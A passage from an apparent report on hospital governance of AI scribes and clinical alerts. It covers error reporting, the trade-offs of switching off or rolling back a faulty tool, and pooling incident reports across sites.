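A plain scribe can therefore put a wrong dose in a patient's record without either national device regulator having a clear duty to collect the report. The hospital then has to report the error through its own system and notify the supplier. It should do both even when it also reports to a regulator, because only the supplier can warn its other customers quickly.

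Duke Health has added a box to its ordinary incident form that staff tick if they think AI was involved. A clinician with AI expertise and the two people accountable for the tool then join the usual review, according to Joyce and colleagues. Concerns that do not affect safety, such as an awkward screen, go on a separate list. Duke's dashboards adjust the number of reports for how often a tool is used, which matters because ten reports from 200 uses are far more worrying than ten from 20,000.

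The tick box works only if the reporter knows that AI was involved, and staff may blame something else or not notice the error at all. Raj Ratwani, who directs a safety research centre at the American health system MedStar, calls MedStar's similar option "a weak solution" in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). In a simulation he described, 75% of physicians missed an error in an AI-drafted reply to a patient. A better form would look up the patient in the AI log and list every tool used in their care over the past month, so that the reporter would only have to describe what went wrong.

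Joint Commission and CHAI want reporting outside the hospital to be voluntary and blinded, meaning that published information does not identify the hospital or the patient. They argue that this encourages learning without a regulatory burden that might hold back innovation. Ratwani says electronic record suppliers' contracts typically leave the hospital liable, and fears the same will happen with AI. Hospitals therefore have a reason to stay silent, since an error report may be used as evidence against them. Joyce and colleagues suggest legal protection for those who share such information.

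Blinded reports are good for finding patterns if they name the product and version, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common a fault is because nobody knows how many hospitals saw it and did not report it. For serious harm, it would be safer to make reporting mandatory regardless of the product's legal status, and the legal protection would make this easier to accept.

Certification does not fill this gap. The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate for responsible AI use in 2026, but it covers hospitals' arrangements for using AI and does not validate individual products, as 24x7 reports. In May, CHAI (2026) published eight sets of governance instructions that hospitals can use to prepare for certification.

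### When switching off does harm

HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026) cites a study of five hospitals in which the doctors who used AI scribes the most saved more than half an hour a day. If the example group has 50 doctors and the scribe saves each of them half an hour a day, switching it off for a day would lose 25 hours of their time, enough for 75 appointments of 20 minutes. Some patients would then wait longer for a diagnosis, and a count of faulty notes would not include that harm.

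Typed notes contain errors too. The table uses the illustrative rates from earlier sections: 0.5% of typed notes are faulty, and clinicians miss one in four faulty drafts.

| What the group does about the 2% fault | Faulty notes entering the record per day |
|---|---|
| Leaves the new version running | 7.5 |
| Returns to typed notes | 5 |
| Returns to the old version | 2.5 |

Rollback is clearly the best choice if the old version is still available. If it isn't, typing prevents 2.5 faulty notes a day but takes those 25 hours. If the update had added a fault to only 1% of notes, typing would prevent none. The severity of the errors can easily matter more than their number, so a fault that produces tenfold doses justifies typing immediately, while one that misspells clinic names does not.

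The group can also limit the scribe without stopping it completely. It can switch the scribe off at one site, for one type of letter or for consultations through an interpreter. Or it can let the scribe keep drafting notes but stop the record system from copying medicines out of them, which removes the most dangerous route for errors and keeps most of the time savings.

Alerts are harder to switch off safely, because nurses who have relied on a sepsis warning for years may check patients less often than they did before they had it. Removing it could then leave patients worse off than if the hospital had never bought it. A hospital that plans to disable an alert should arrange extra observations first, unless the alert is so misleading that waiting is more dangerous.

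### Coordinating across sites

Hospitals that use the same model can find a rare fault much sooner if they pool their error reports. Suppose an update causes a serious error in one of every 10,000 notes, staff report one in ten of these errors, and it takes three reports before anyone recognises a pattern. About 30 errors would occur before the fault was found. The example group, with 7,000 notes a week, would take 43 weeks to reach that point. Thirty groups of the same size that pooled their reports would take ten days and have about 30 serious errors in total, compared with about 900 if each group waited for its own three reports.

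Reports can be pooled only if they are comparable. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* borrows the case definition from public health, where doctors agree on what counts as a case of a disease before they count cases. For an AI scribe, a report could state the product, version, date, type of error and severity, and whether the error reached a patient. The paper also proposes thresholds for escalating a problem beyond one hospital, followed by joint investigation and repair. Its argument is conceptual and leaves the cost and legal basis to later work.

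The American College of Radiology already runs a registry that automatically collects results from certain AI tools at participating hospitals. The College sends each hospital its own figures and looks for wider trends. Joyce and colleagues present the registry, user groups and learning networks as models for other fields. NHS England already keeps the registry of scribe suppliers, so it would be the natural body to pass on warnings about scribes that the MHRA does not regulate.

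If one hospital's alarm automatically stopped the scribe everywhere, a false alarm would make thirty groups lose appointments on the same day. Even a real fault might come from one hospital's template or microphones and not affect the others. It makes more sense to share the warning within hours and let each hospital check its own notes for the same error. The supplier should withdraw the version from every site once it confirms that the fault is in the shared model, or sooner if the reported error could kill someone.
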